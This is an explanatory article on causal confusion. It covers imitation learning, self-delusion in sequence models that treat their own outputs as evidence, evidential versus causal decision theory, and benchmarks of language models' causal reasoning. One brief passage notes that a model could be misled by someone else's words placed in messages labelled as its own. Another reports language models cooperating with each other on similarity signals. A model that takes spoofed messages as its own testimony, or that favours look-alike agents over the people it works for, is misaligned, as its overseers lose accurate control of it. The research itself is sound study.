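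Designers don't always know in advance what an agent will need to remember, so Allen and colleagues trained agents to develop a useful memory themselves. Each agent had a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and made two estimates of future reward, one relying more on bootstrapping than the other. Training pushed the two estimates closer together as well as improving the agent's rewards. On a set of difficult problems with hidden information, these agents often did significantly better than similar agents with a single estimate, and never did worse. Ashton had suggested a recurrent network for the dog's problem but didn't try one.

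An agent can't remember what it never observed. If the hotel owner secretly presses the button, the dog's history doesn't show which readings were forced. At best, the dog can learn how reliable high readings are on average, and that average will be wrong as soon as the owner changes his habits. Similarly, if the button is faulty, as described earlier, the dog can remember a press without knowing whether it worked, although it can still learn the correct chance of sun after a press and a high reading. Ashton also points out that an action's effects may last longer than any fixed stretch of history.

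The dog can learn from its own experience of pressing the button, but a program that learns only by copying an expert has no such experience. A longer history can even make the program perform worse.

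## Learning to drive from a driver whose dashboard shows the brake light

In imitation learning, a program learns a task from records of an expert performing it, without receiving any reward. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, each record pairs an observation with the action the expert took, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the observation. The program then performs the task by taking whichever action it predicts the expert would take.

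De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One program learns to imitate the driver from images of the windshield and dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, only the program trained without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake only when the light is on.

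### A light that follows the brake

Braking causes the light, but the light also predicts braking, because whatever made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there. As an invented example, suppose the recordings contain 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes in exactly the frames where a pedestrian is ahead. There are ten pedestrians, each ahead for ten frames, and the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous frame.

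| Pedestrian ahead | Light | Driver | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | brakes | 90 |
| yes | off | brakes | 10 |
| no | on | does not brake | 10 |
| no | off | does not brake | 890 |

A program that copies the light is right in 980 of the 1,000 frames. A program that ignored the light and judged correctly from the road in 97% of frames would score lower. But when the copying program drives, the light is off at the start, so the program doesn't brake, the light stays off, and the car hits all ten pedestrians. If the light came on for some other reason, the program would brake and never stop braking.

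In the recordings, the driver brakes in 90 of the 100 frames with the light on, so P(brakes | light on) = 0.9. If a mechanic rewired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians, so P(brakes | do(light on)) = 0.1. Like the air pressure, the pedestrian is a common cause, in this case of the light (through the earlier braking) and of the next braking. Once the program drives, its own last action sets the light, and the light carries no information about the road.

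The program's predictions depend on the assumption Dawid warned about, that an indicator means the same thing however it got its value. Unlike the reward-driven dog, which pressed the button to produce a particular reading, the program only predicts, using what it learned while someone else was driving.

De Haan and colleagues argue that the program should instead learn what the expert would do if somebody set the observations from outside. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a program can predict the expert's response to every such change only if it has identified which inputs influence the expert.

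### More information, worse performance

To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The networks in each pair had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but one could also see the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, that action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

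All the networks predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the networks that were not given the previous action as input approached the expert's performance. The networks that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action had the lower prediction error but played worse.

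De Haan and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier work on driving. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the expert. The networks received the view from the front of the car and an overhead map of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In one version, the map also showed where the car had recently been.

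| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (error in predicting the expert, lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 m | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 m | 3.38 | 6.49 |

Adding history improved the predictions but cut the distance the car drove between interventions by 46%. The game intervened whenever the car got stuck or stopped for 30 seconds, and a network that had learned to stay stopped would often trigger this. But the results don't show what the network was copying, and Wang and colleagues attributed the failure to overfitting, meaning that the network fit the expert's recorded situations too closely. De Haan and colleagues called the figures strong evidence of causal confusion, but their own tests are stronger evidence because they added only the previous action.

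### Trying every guess about what matters

A program can't always find the right inputs by analyzing the recordings more closely. In MountainCar, the previous action gave more information about the expert's next action (0.654 bits) than one of the two true causes did (0.377 bits). A standard method checks whether each input adds information once the previous moment is known. The previous moment almost fully determines the current one, so none of the three inputs added much, and the method would have rejected the true causes too.

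The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. Each of the n inputs either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible guesses about which ones do. In the first stage, they train a single network to handle all of these guesses. At each training step, they choose a guess at random, set the inputs it excludes to zero, and give the network the guess as an extra input. The trained network can then act on any guess, for example "use the road and ignore the light".

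The next stage is to find the right guess, in one of two ways:

- **Asking the expert.** The program acts on various guesses and collects the situations it meets. It picks those where the guesses disagree most about what to do, asks the expert what to do there, and favours guesses that match the answers.
- **Acting.** The program tries a guess for a whole episode and records the total reward. It then fits a weight to each input, according to how much including that input seems to raise the reward, and tries guesses with high total weight more often.

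In the driving example, a guess that relied on the brake light would soon do badly under either method. Thirty inputs allow more than a billion guesses, but the second method estimates only 30 weights and a constant. This saves a great deal of time, though it assumes that each input helps or hurts by about the same amount whichever other inputs the program uses.

Acting worked better than asking the expert, which helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. After only tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, acting identified the true causes and nearly matched the networks trained without the previous action. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. Acting then closed the gap in Pong and UpNDown and narrowed it in Enduro. In Pong, the program kept the inputs that described the ball and paddles and dropped those that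 described the number in the corner.

Acting and asking the expert both replace passive observation with experiments, but they need inputs that separate causes from distractions. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained a mix of all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after acting and from −140 to −165 after asking the expert. Acting also needs a reward signal, which plain imitation does not.

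### Is the error causal?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, a difference between the situations the program meets when it acts and those in its training data. Feedback makes the shift worse, because each mistake changes what the program sees next. Suppose a program errs once in 1,000 steps on the expert's recordings and then acts for 100 steps. If its mistakes didn't lead to others, it would make 0.1 errors on average. If one mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it keeps making mistakes, the worst-case bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10 errors.

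Spencer and colleagues' main argument is that the supposed confounder in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues isn't hidden. The confounder is the previous state and action, and all the variables are observed. If the recordings cover every kind of situation and the network is flexible enough, behavioural cloning will learn the expert's true rule from enough data.

In ten frames of the table, a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, and the driver always brakes. In another ten, the pedestrian has gone but the light is still on, and the driver never brakes. The pedestrian therefore screens off the light from the braking. A program that could detect pedestrians perfectly would learn to ignore the light if it had enough of these rare frames.

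Spencer and colleagues also trained their own networks on standard tasks, using 25 demonstrations each. Plain behavioural cloning usually came close to the expert, and adding the previous action mostly did little harm. In MountainCar, the average score was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it. The largest drop was in Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, where the score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 but varied widely between runs. The comparison didn't include Hopper or the Atari games, so it didn't test most of the original failures.

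A researcher could test between the two diagnoses by adding recordings and checking whether the network still does worse when it is given the previous action. If the trouble is feedback and too few examples, a flexible network with enough varied recordings should do as well with the previous action as without it. If the expert is responding to something the recordings leave out, the gap should remain however much data there is. Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden cause would have this effect. The network must be able to represent the expert's rule, because one that is too simple can keep failing with unlimited data even when nothing is hidden.

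The 2019 results don't settle this, since some networks caught up when given more demonstrations and others still hadn't when the data ran out. The two accounts are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a shortage of rare frames can explain why a program comes to rely on the light, and the causal graph explains why the light stops being a useful guide to braking once the program is driving.

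The diagnosis affects the choice of remedy. Spencer and colleagues propose running the program in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, then giving more weight to the recorded frames that resemble them. For the car, the ten frames with a pedestrian ahead and the light off would get more weight. This method requires no further help from the expert, but it can't work if the expert never got into the situations the program gets into.

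### When the driver sees more than the camera

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver. The light is then the program's best clue to the driver's next action, and more recordings won't change this. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) study hidden causes of this kind in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*. They note that the hazard that makes a driver brake can be treated as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light, although in the problems de Haan and Spencer studied, the program's observations already included the hazard.

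They distinguish causes that only the expert can see from disturbances that nobody can see. In their example, an airline's experts know about seasonal demand when they set a profit margin, but the records don't mention it. The actual ticket price also depends on operating costs that the experts don't yet know. The recorded action is then

recorded price = the expert's intended price + a hidden disturbance

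A program needs past prices to work out the season. But the hidden disturbance also affects recent prices, so a program that only predicts the next price from past ones will also learn to copy the disturbance.

Shao and colleagues get around this by using older history as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the recent history but is unrelated to the current disturbance. They assume disturbances more than a certain number of steps apart are independent. The program first learns to generate plausible recent histories from older ones. It then learns a policy whose actions, averaged over these histories, match the recorded actions.

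In a simulated version of the ticket problem, ordinary behavioural cloning did little better than acting at random, even when it could use past prices. The new method came closest to the expert. Its advantage shrank as the disturbances lasted longer, because the program had to rely on older and less informative history. The method requires the disturbance to be added to the expert's intended action, and the user has to know roughly how long disturbances last, which they generally can't confirm from the data.

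*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) also distinguishes predicting the expert's action from determining what the expert would do if somebody set the current state. Another approach is to let the program learn from its own attempts. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* that programs trained this way can cope with hidden information if they remember enough history. Programs trained only on the expert's recordings can rely too heavily on their own past actions, much as a sequence model can treat its own outputs as evidence about a hidden state.

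### A drone that repeats its last command

Masking the dashboard would be the simplest remedy, but it works only if nothing else gives the same information. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) trained a simulated drone on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through forests. The drone's typical error in speed on held-out recordings was only 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 test missions.

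To find out why, Lee replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Replacing the image or the goal changed the drone's command by a median of 0.01 metres per second, but replacing its last command changed it by 0.85. The drone was repeating its last command and barely responding to the trees. This test intervenes on the program's inputs, like switching the brake light on by hand to see whether the program brakes.

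When Lee withheld the last command, the drone copied its measured speed instead. Lee also tried DAgger, a method in which the learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains on those answers. The drone completed 21% of 180 missions after one round and 13% after a second. In a third round, Lee withheld both the last command and the speed. This stopped the direct copying, but the drone then predicted the expert's actions less accurately and completed no more missions than after the first round.

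The expert had information about the forest that the drone's camera couldn't supply, so hidden causes and unfamiliar situations could both have contributed to the copying. The fact that it persisted despite millions of frames therefore doesn't necessarily count against Spencer and colleagues.

### A correction that relearns the whole task

Withholding an input worked much better for a robot arm. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, start with a large trained model, the base model, and leave it unchanged. When it makes a mistake, a human operator takes over. A small correction module learns from these takeovers, and the robot then adds the module's output to the base model's action. The module's training target is

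correction = operator's action − base model's action

Suppose the base model would move the gripper 5 cm to the right and the operator moves it 3 cm. The module's target is the difference, 3 − 5 = −2 cm. If the module sees the action it has to correct, it can get the −5 by copying that action with a minus sign. It still has to learn the 3, which is the operator's whole action.

Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is equivalent to cloning the operator from the same inputs, provided the module sees the base model's action and can represent any function of its inputs. Adding the base model's action to any correction gives a complete policy with the same error, and subtracting it recovers the correction. Guo and colleagues conclude that the module relearns the whole task from a few takeovers, in the very situations where a much larger model has failed. More data cannot remove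 the shortcut, because the copied action is part of the target.

The evidence that the base model's skill is wasted comes from an experiment in which a simulated robot placed a soft pad on a target. The theorem alone doesn't show this, since a cloned policy that sees the base model's action could still use it well.

| | Success rate | Overlap between pad and target |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 57.5% | 39.3% |
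| With a correction module that does not see the base action | 95.0% | 80.4% |
| With a correction module that sees the base action | 40.0% | 50.9% |

The module that didn't see the full base action received the action's size but not its direction. When the module saw the full action, the gripper often hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out. If the robot had ten trials at each of four target positions, as in the competition the simulation was based on, it succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with no module, 38 with the module that didn't see the full action, and 16 with the module that did. The difference between the two modules is then far too large to be chance. The evidence that the module with the full action was worse than no module is weaker, especially as that module improved the overlap.

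Guo and colleagues don't think their fix settles the wider problem. They note that Spencer and colleagues rejected the causal diagnosis, but they still consider the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", whatever it is called. Each known case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. The general remedy is to ask the expert about the situations the program gets into, but this takes a lot of work, and Lee's drone still failed most of its missions after two rounds of it.

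## Sequence models that take their own outputs as evidence

A driving program that brakes whenever its brake light is on misreads a sign of its own last action, and a sequence model can misread the action itself. A sequence model predicts the next item from the items before it, as a language model predicts the next word. If the sequence is a record of an expert's actions and the observations that followed them, the model learns to predict the expert's next move. Developers can then use the model to act by repeatedly drawing a move from its predictions, carrying it out, and adding the move and its result to the record.

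Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that this can fail when the expert knew something that the model can't observe. Each move in the records is partial evidence of what the expert knew. The model also updates on its own moves as though an expert had made them, although they provide no such evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

### The prize and the frog

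One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

A model that only observes the expert predicts well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 0.5 of holding the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there and correctly predicts, with certainty, that the expert will find it.

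Now suppose the model has to choose. It expects the expert to pick either box with equal probability, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it did on the expert's, it again becomes certain of a prize, and it would have been just as certain with box 2. If it treats the choice as an intervention, it deletes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice and gets

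P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

The expert's choice is like the reading of an always accurate barometer that no one has touched, while the model's choice is like pressing the button that changes the reading.

EDT doesn't make this mistake if the agent has accurate beliefs about itself. It uses the probability of a prize given that this model opens box 1, which is 0.5, rather than the probability given that the expert opens it, which is 1. The model's choice depends only on its inputs and a random draw, so anyone who knows the inputs learns nothing more about the prize from the choice. The inputs play the same role as the ache that the dog notices before it presses the button.

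### The factor that drops out

Here θ is the hidden fact, a is the act, and o is what the model observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Act as an observation: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Act as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if the hidden fact were θ. It keeps the last factor, so the model still learns from the result of its act. If the model opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first formula gives both boxes zero probability because no expert in the records ever found a frog, so the model has no prediction.

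Ortega and colleagues also tried both formulas on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model with no idea which arm is best pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Under the second formula, the probability that arm 3 is best falls from 0.2 to 0.08. Under the first, it rises to 0.33, because the model treats its own pull as an expert's recommendation and gives that more weight than the loss.

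The false belief can then sustain itself. Suppose arm 1 is best but the model assigns nearly all its probability to arm 3 being best. In a typical round, the model's own pulls multiply the odds of arm 3 over arm 1 by about 2.4, while the payouts divide them by only about 1.5. In three runs of 20 rounds using the first formula, the model settled on the best arm once and on a wrong arm twice. In one of those two, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won five. In all three runs using the second formula, the model ended up mostly pulling the best arm. Three runs only illustrate the problem, but the calculation shows why more rounds wouldn't correct a model that already assigns nearly all its probability to the wrong arm.

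### Which words are the model's own?

A language model's actions are the words it writes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer tells it twice that there are tacos, and each time it agrees, then goes back to cheeseburgers when asked again. In text written by people, a statement about a menu is good evidence about the menu, because the writer has usually seen it. The chatbot's statement was a guess, but it stays in the conversation and the model can use it as evidence. Training a later model on generated text can strengthen the same errors.

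To discount its own words, a model has to distinguish them from other people's. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested 25 models by placing the same text in a message labelled as coming from the model, the user, or the system that gives the model its instructions. In 13 models, the internal representation of the text differed distinctly when the message was labelled as the model's own. Seven of these could also identify the message as their own. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, assigned a probability of 0.77 to having written its own messages and at most 0.07 to having written the others. No model without the distinct internal representation could identify its own messages.

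Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six models. Removing it made the models stop claiming their own messages as theirs, and adding it to a user's message made them more likely to claim that message. Li and colleagues compare the mark to corollary discharge, a signal by which an animal's nervous system registers that the animal itself caused a sensation. Corollary discharge helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. Ortega and colleagues had already made the same comparison.

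A model could recognise a sentence as its own and still treat it as an expert's testimony, so the mark alone is not enough. Researchers could use the editing method to test how a model uses the mark. They could show it the prize-or-frog records, have it choose a box at random, and ask for the chance of a prize. If the model uses the mark to discount its own choices, it should answer about 0.5, and removing the mark should push the answer towards 1. The mark also follows the label on a message, whoever wrote the text, so a developer could mislead a model by putting someone else's words in messages labelled as its own.

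### Training with an expert on hand

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to have the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts watches. At each turn, the model predicts the expert's move, then draws its own move from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the model's penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the expert's move. Only the model's move goes into the record. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, because the expert's move never takes place. When the model predicts an observation, its penalty depends on what actually happened, which they call factual teaching.

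The past moves in these records came from the model, so they carry no information about the hidden facts beyond what the model had already observed. A flexible enough network therefore learns to give them no weight as evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that its predictions approach

P(next expert move | do(past moves), past observations)

The procedure is similar to DAgger, the method Lee used on the drone. DAgger becomes less useful as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but here the expert's help remains necessary no matter how much data there is.

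The method doesn't work with recordings alone. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording can't show what would have followed. Switching to a recording where the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different box in that recording. Ortega and colleagues called this an open problem and suggested that a model would need explicit hypotheses about what the expert knew.

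Plain conditioning is harmless if the expert had no hidden information or if the observations reveal it. If the box were glass, the prize would be visible and the model could safely imitate the expert. In richer settings, a long enough history often shows what the task is, so the model's own moves can distort little. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) also defends training on recordings first. This stage takes the most data and teaches the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, and a short period of further training on the correct distribution can then remove the delusion.

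### Asking for a good result

Some developers train a model on records that include the final score, then ask it for the actions that go with a high score. Ortega and colleagues warn that this doesn't work in general, because the user's choice of a score is an act. Conditioning on that score gives the model false information about the hidden facts.

Suppose a player can take either 5 coins or a sealed box, which contains 10 coins one time in ten and is otherwise empty. A model is trained on records of players who chose at random. Everyone who ended with 10 coins had taken the box, so the model always takes the box when asked what to do "given a result of 10 coins". It wins an average of 1 coin, when it could have had 5 by taking the coins. A result of 10 in the records is evidence that the box was full, but asking the model for 10 coins doesn't change what is in the box.

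This is the naive indicator rule again, with the final score as the indicator. The request would be reasonable if the result depended only on the player's choice, as it does when asking for 5 coins always gets them.

### Does the weather drive the reading?

An agent learns nothing new about the hidden facts from its own choice, but it can learn something from the result that it could never learn by watching. In *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality*, Ortega (2015) imagines a visitor from another planet who knows that barometer readings and weather go together but not which one controls the other. Ortega pairs low readings with sunshine, but the version below uses the usual pairing of low readings with bad weather.

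The visitor considers two hypotheses equally likely, that the weather influences the reading and that the reading influences the weather. Both predict that high and low readings are equally common, that sun and rain are equally common, and that three days in four have either a high reading and sun or a low reading and rain. As with the barometer and the thermostat, the visitor can't tell the hypotheses apart by watching.

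Suppose the visitor sets the needle to "high" and then sees rain. If the weather drives the reading, setting the needle has no effect on the weather, so the chance of rain was 1/2. If the reading drives the weather, the chance of rain was only 1/4. The probability of the first hypothesis is now

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3

| What the visitor does and sees | Probability that the weather drives the reading |
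|---|---|
| watches a high reading and rain | 1/2 |
| sets "high" and has not yet looked outside | 1/2 |
| sets "high" and sees rain | 2/3 |
| sets "high" and sees sun | 2/5 |

One trial provides little evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If the visitor sets the needle on 20 days and the weather fails to match it on ten of them, the probability rises to about 95%. A visitor who forgot having set the needle would stay at 1/2 throughout. Treating one's own act as an observation can therefore hide real evidence. It can also create false evidence, as it did with the boxes.

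An agent learns nothing from an act if every hypothesis predicts the same result. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) describes an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn each day, believing that the sun wouldn't rise without it. Skipping the ritual once would expose the mistake, but the members expect that to be disastrous, so they never do it. The paper calls this a steady state, in which the best act according to an agent's beliefs never produces evidence that changes those beliefs.

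An agent can also keep changing its mind forever. In another example, the agent thinks one of two options pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both pay out 50% of the time. Whichever option the agent keeps choosing starts to look like the worse one, so the agent switches back and forth without ever considering that the two might be equal.

### When an act counts as an intervention

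The visitor's reasoning assumes that setting the needle is a real intervention. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) state a condition for this called intervention independence. The agent's own control signal must determine the variable's new value, independently of the variable's usual causes and the chance factors that normally affect it. Chang and Geng prove that when this condition holds, the results of the act follow P(outcome | do(X = x)). The proof has the same basis as the truncated product.

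The aching dog breaks the condition because low pressure makes it press. The same problem could mislead the visitor. Suppose the weather drives the reading, but the visitor senses damp air without noticing and sets the needle to match the weather on three days in four. After 15 matches in 20 days, the visitor would be 93% sure that the needle controls the weather.

The agent's signal must also be independent of anything else that affects the outcome, including things that don't normally affect the variable being set. If damp air brings rain without moving the needle, and also makes the dog press, the press is independent of everything that usually moves the needle but is still evidence of rain. A coin toss would meet both requirements.

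Chang and Geng expect software agents to satisfy the condition often, for example when they run code or write to a database. The condition fails when the process under study also carries out the intervention, as when a language model rephrases a question to itself. They also simulated a case where the condition holds, in which a hidden factor influences both X and Y but X has no effect on Y. A learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99% sure that X causes Y. A learner that recorded what followed its own interventions brought that confidence down to 1% within about 50 episodes.

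### Evidential and causal choice over many steps

Treating every past act as an intervention goes further than CDT requires. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, a paper that dates from 2015, extend both theories to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. A hidden state s may influence the agent's acts as well as its observations. For the next observation e, the two theories use

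EDT: Σ P(s | history, a) × P(e | s, history, a)

CDT: Σ P(s | history) × P(e | s, history, a)

where the sums run over the possible hidden states. EDT uses the act under consideration as evidence about the hidden state, and CDT does not. But the history includes the agent's past acts, and both theories treat those as evidence. This makes sense if the agent has an accurate model of its own tendencies. If it used the expert's habits instead, a CDT agent would expect a prize with probability 0.5 before choosing a box and be certain of one afterwards, so it would have the delusion one step late.

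EDT has two versions here, because an agent can condition only on its next act or on its whole plan for the future. CDT has only one version, because future interventions provide no evidence about the present. The two versions of EDT lead to different choices in a variant of the smoking lesion about a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Before any kitten appears, the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole plan reasons that it would refuse to pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor.

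| Problem | EDT, next act | EDT, whole plan | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb, with a contract against taking both | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box |
| Newcomb, with a chance to look inside first | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | doesn't care about looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | doesn't pet | doesn't pet | pets |
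| Kitten, with a doctor available | sees the doctor, doesn't pet | skips the doctor, doesn't pet | sees the doctor, pets |

The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if it can do so before the prediction, because signing causes the predictor to expect it to take one box. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility it yields, and conclude that neither theory is satisfactory, because CDT does worse in the Newcomb cases and EDT does worse in the kitten case. The results for CDT also depend on which uncertainties the modeller assigns to the hidden state. If the modeller moves all of the uncertainties out of the hidden state, CDT agrees with the next-act version of EDT, though nothing the agent could observe has changed.

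### Keeping the evidential link on purpose

Some correlations between an agent's choice and the world are worth keeping. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict both their own actions and everything else, using each prediction to inform the other. They argue that such agents should reason according to EDT when they meet agents like themselves.

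The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing (the numbers are invented). If the other agent makes the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff under EDT is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two exact copies using EDT would therefore cooperate and get 3 each, while two CDT agents would defect and get 1 each.

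A causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the other copy's choice doesn't depend on this one and that defecting gives a better outcome whatever the other copy does. But the correlation between the copies' choices is real, because one program produces both. In the prize-or-frog case, by contrast, the records link the prize to the expert's choice, and the model wrongly applies that link to its own. An evidential agent with an accurate model of itself would get both cases right by its own standards, assigning a probability of 0.5 to the prize and nearly 1 to its copy's cooperation.

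An accurate self-model is a demanding requirement. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a stable pattern of play, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response given its beliefs, including those about how similar the agents are. The proof assumes that the hypotheses each agent considers include the true description of the world with the agent in it. They also show that a preference for simple hypotheses favours the hypothesis that the agents are similar, because a world that runs one program twice has a shorter description than a world that runs two different programs. That preference could lead an agent to expect cooperation from another agent that only looks similar to it.

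*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate with each other. One of its measures is how often two models give the same answers to Newcomb-like questions, where random answers would agree about 34% of the time. Such agreement is much weaker evidence than sharing a program, since two models could give the same answers and still act differently when something is at stake.

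### Can language models tell seeing from doing?

Most causal reasoning tests for language models involve systems outside the model, so they can show whether it distinguishes a correlation from the effect of an intervention, but not whether it discounts its own outputs as evidence. In an early test, *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo was best at predicting what interventions would change in small causal graphs, and LLaMA models did poorly.

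Chang and Geng gave six models 1,360 written scenarios in which the answer suggested by the correlation was wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave that answer in 17.3% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5%, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in 0.9%. Some of these answers may be defensible. For example, all six models answered that printing money to pay war reparations caused Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s. The benchmark counts this as wrong because nobody observed what would have happened under other policies.

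When Chang and Geng asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 corrected only 25% of its mistakes and abandoned 20% of its correct answers. A critique that named the causal error raised corrections to 78%, but the critique also revealed that the answer was wrong. GPT-5.2 did about as well with equally detailed feedback that avoided causal terms, so its improvement doesn't seem to depend on the causal content.

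Letting a model intervene doesn't guarantee that it learns more. In the *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026), models had to work out a causal graph. When Sonnet 4.6 could intervene as well as observe, its score fell from 39.3% to 36.9% at one difficulty level and from 40.1% to 31.9% at another. Adding interventions to the training data didn't reliably help either in *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which used artificial worlds where X raises Y although the two are negatively correlated. As the share of interventional data rose from none to all, the models' accuracy in judging the direction of the effect went from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, which was never better than guessing.

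The most detailed recent test is in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). A simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly. The model has about 25 controls and 15 experiments. In each experiment, it can either measure 400 units as they are or set controls on a fresh 400. It then recommends a repair and explains the cause. Each control has a realistic name but a randomly assigned causal role, so the model can't rely on what it already knows. The model passes if its repair achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and its explanation is mostly right.

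GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models passed in fewer than 4%. The systems contain nine kinds of trap, and the share of successful repairs varied widely between them:

| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| a control changes the reported outcome but not the true one | 72% | 78% | 72% |
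| the correlation points in the wrong direction | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| two controls work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| two independent causes both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

These models usually avoided the first trap, which is the barometer's button, but they had far more trouble finding several causes at once. The figures for the two GPT models come from only six systems per trap, with three runs on each, while those for Opus come from 60 systems.

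Chen and colleagues also asked direct questions, such as whether one named variable affects another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% right, although it almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra was the best at repairs but got 62% of the questions right. In the repair task, most open-weight models tested a control that acted on the true cause by itself in fewer than half of the systems. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. When a model tried a repair that worked, it almost always recommended that repair.
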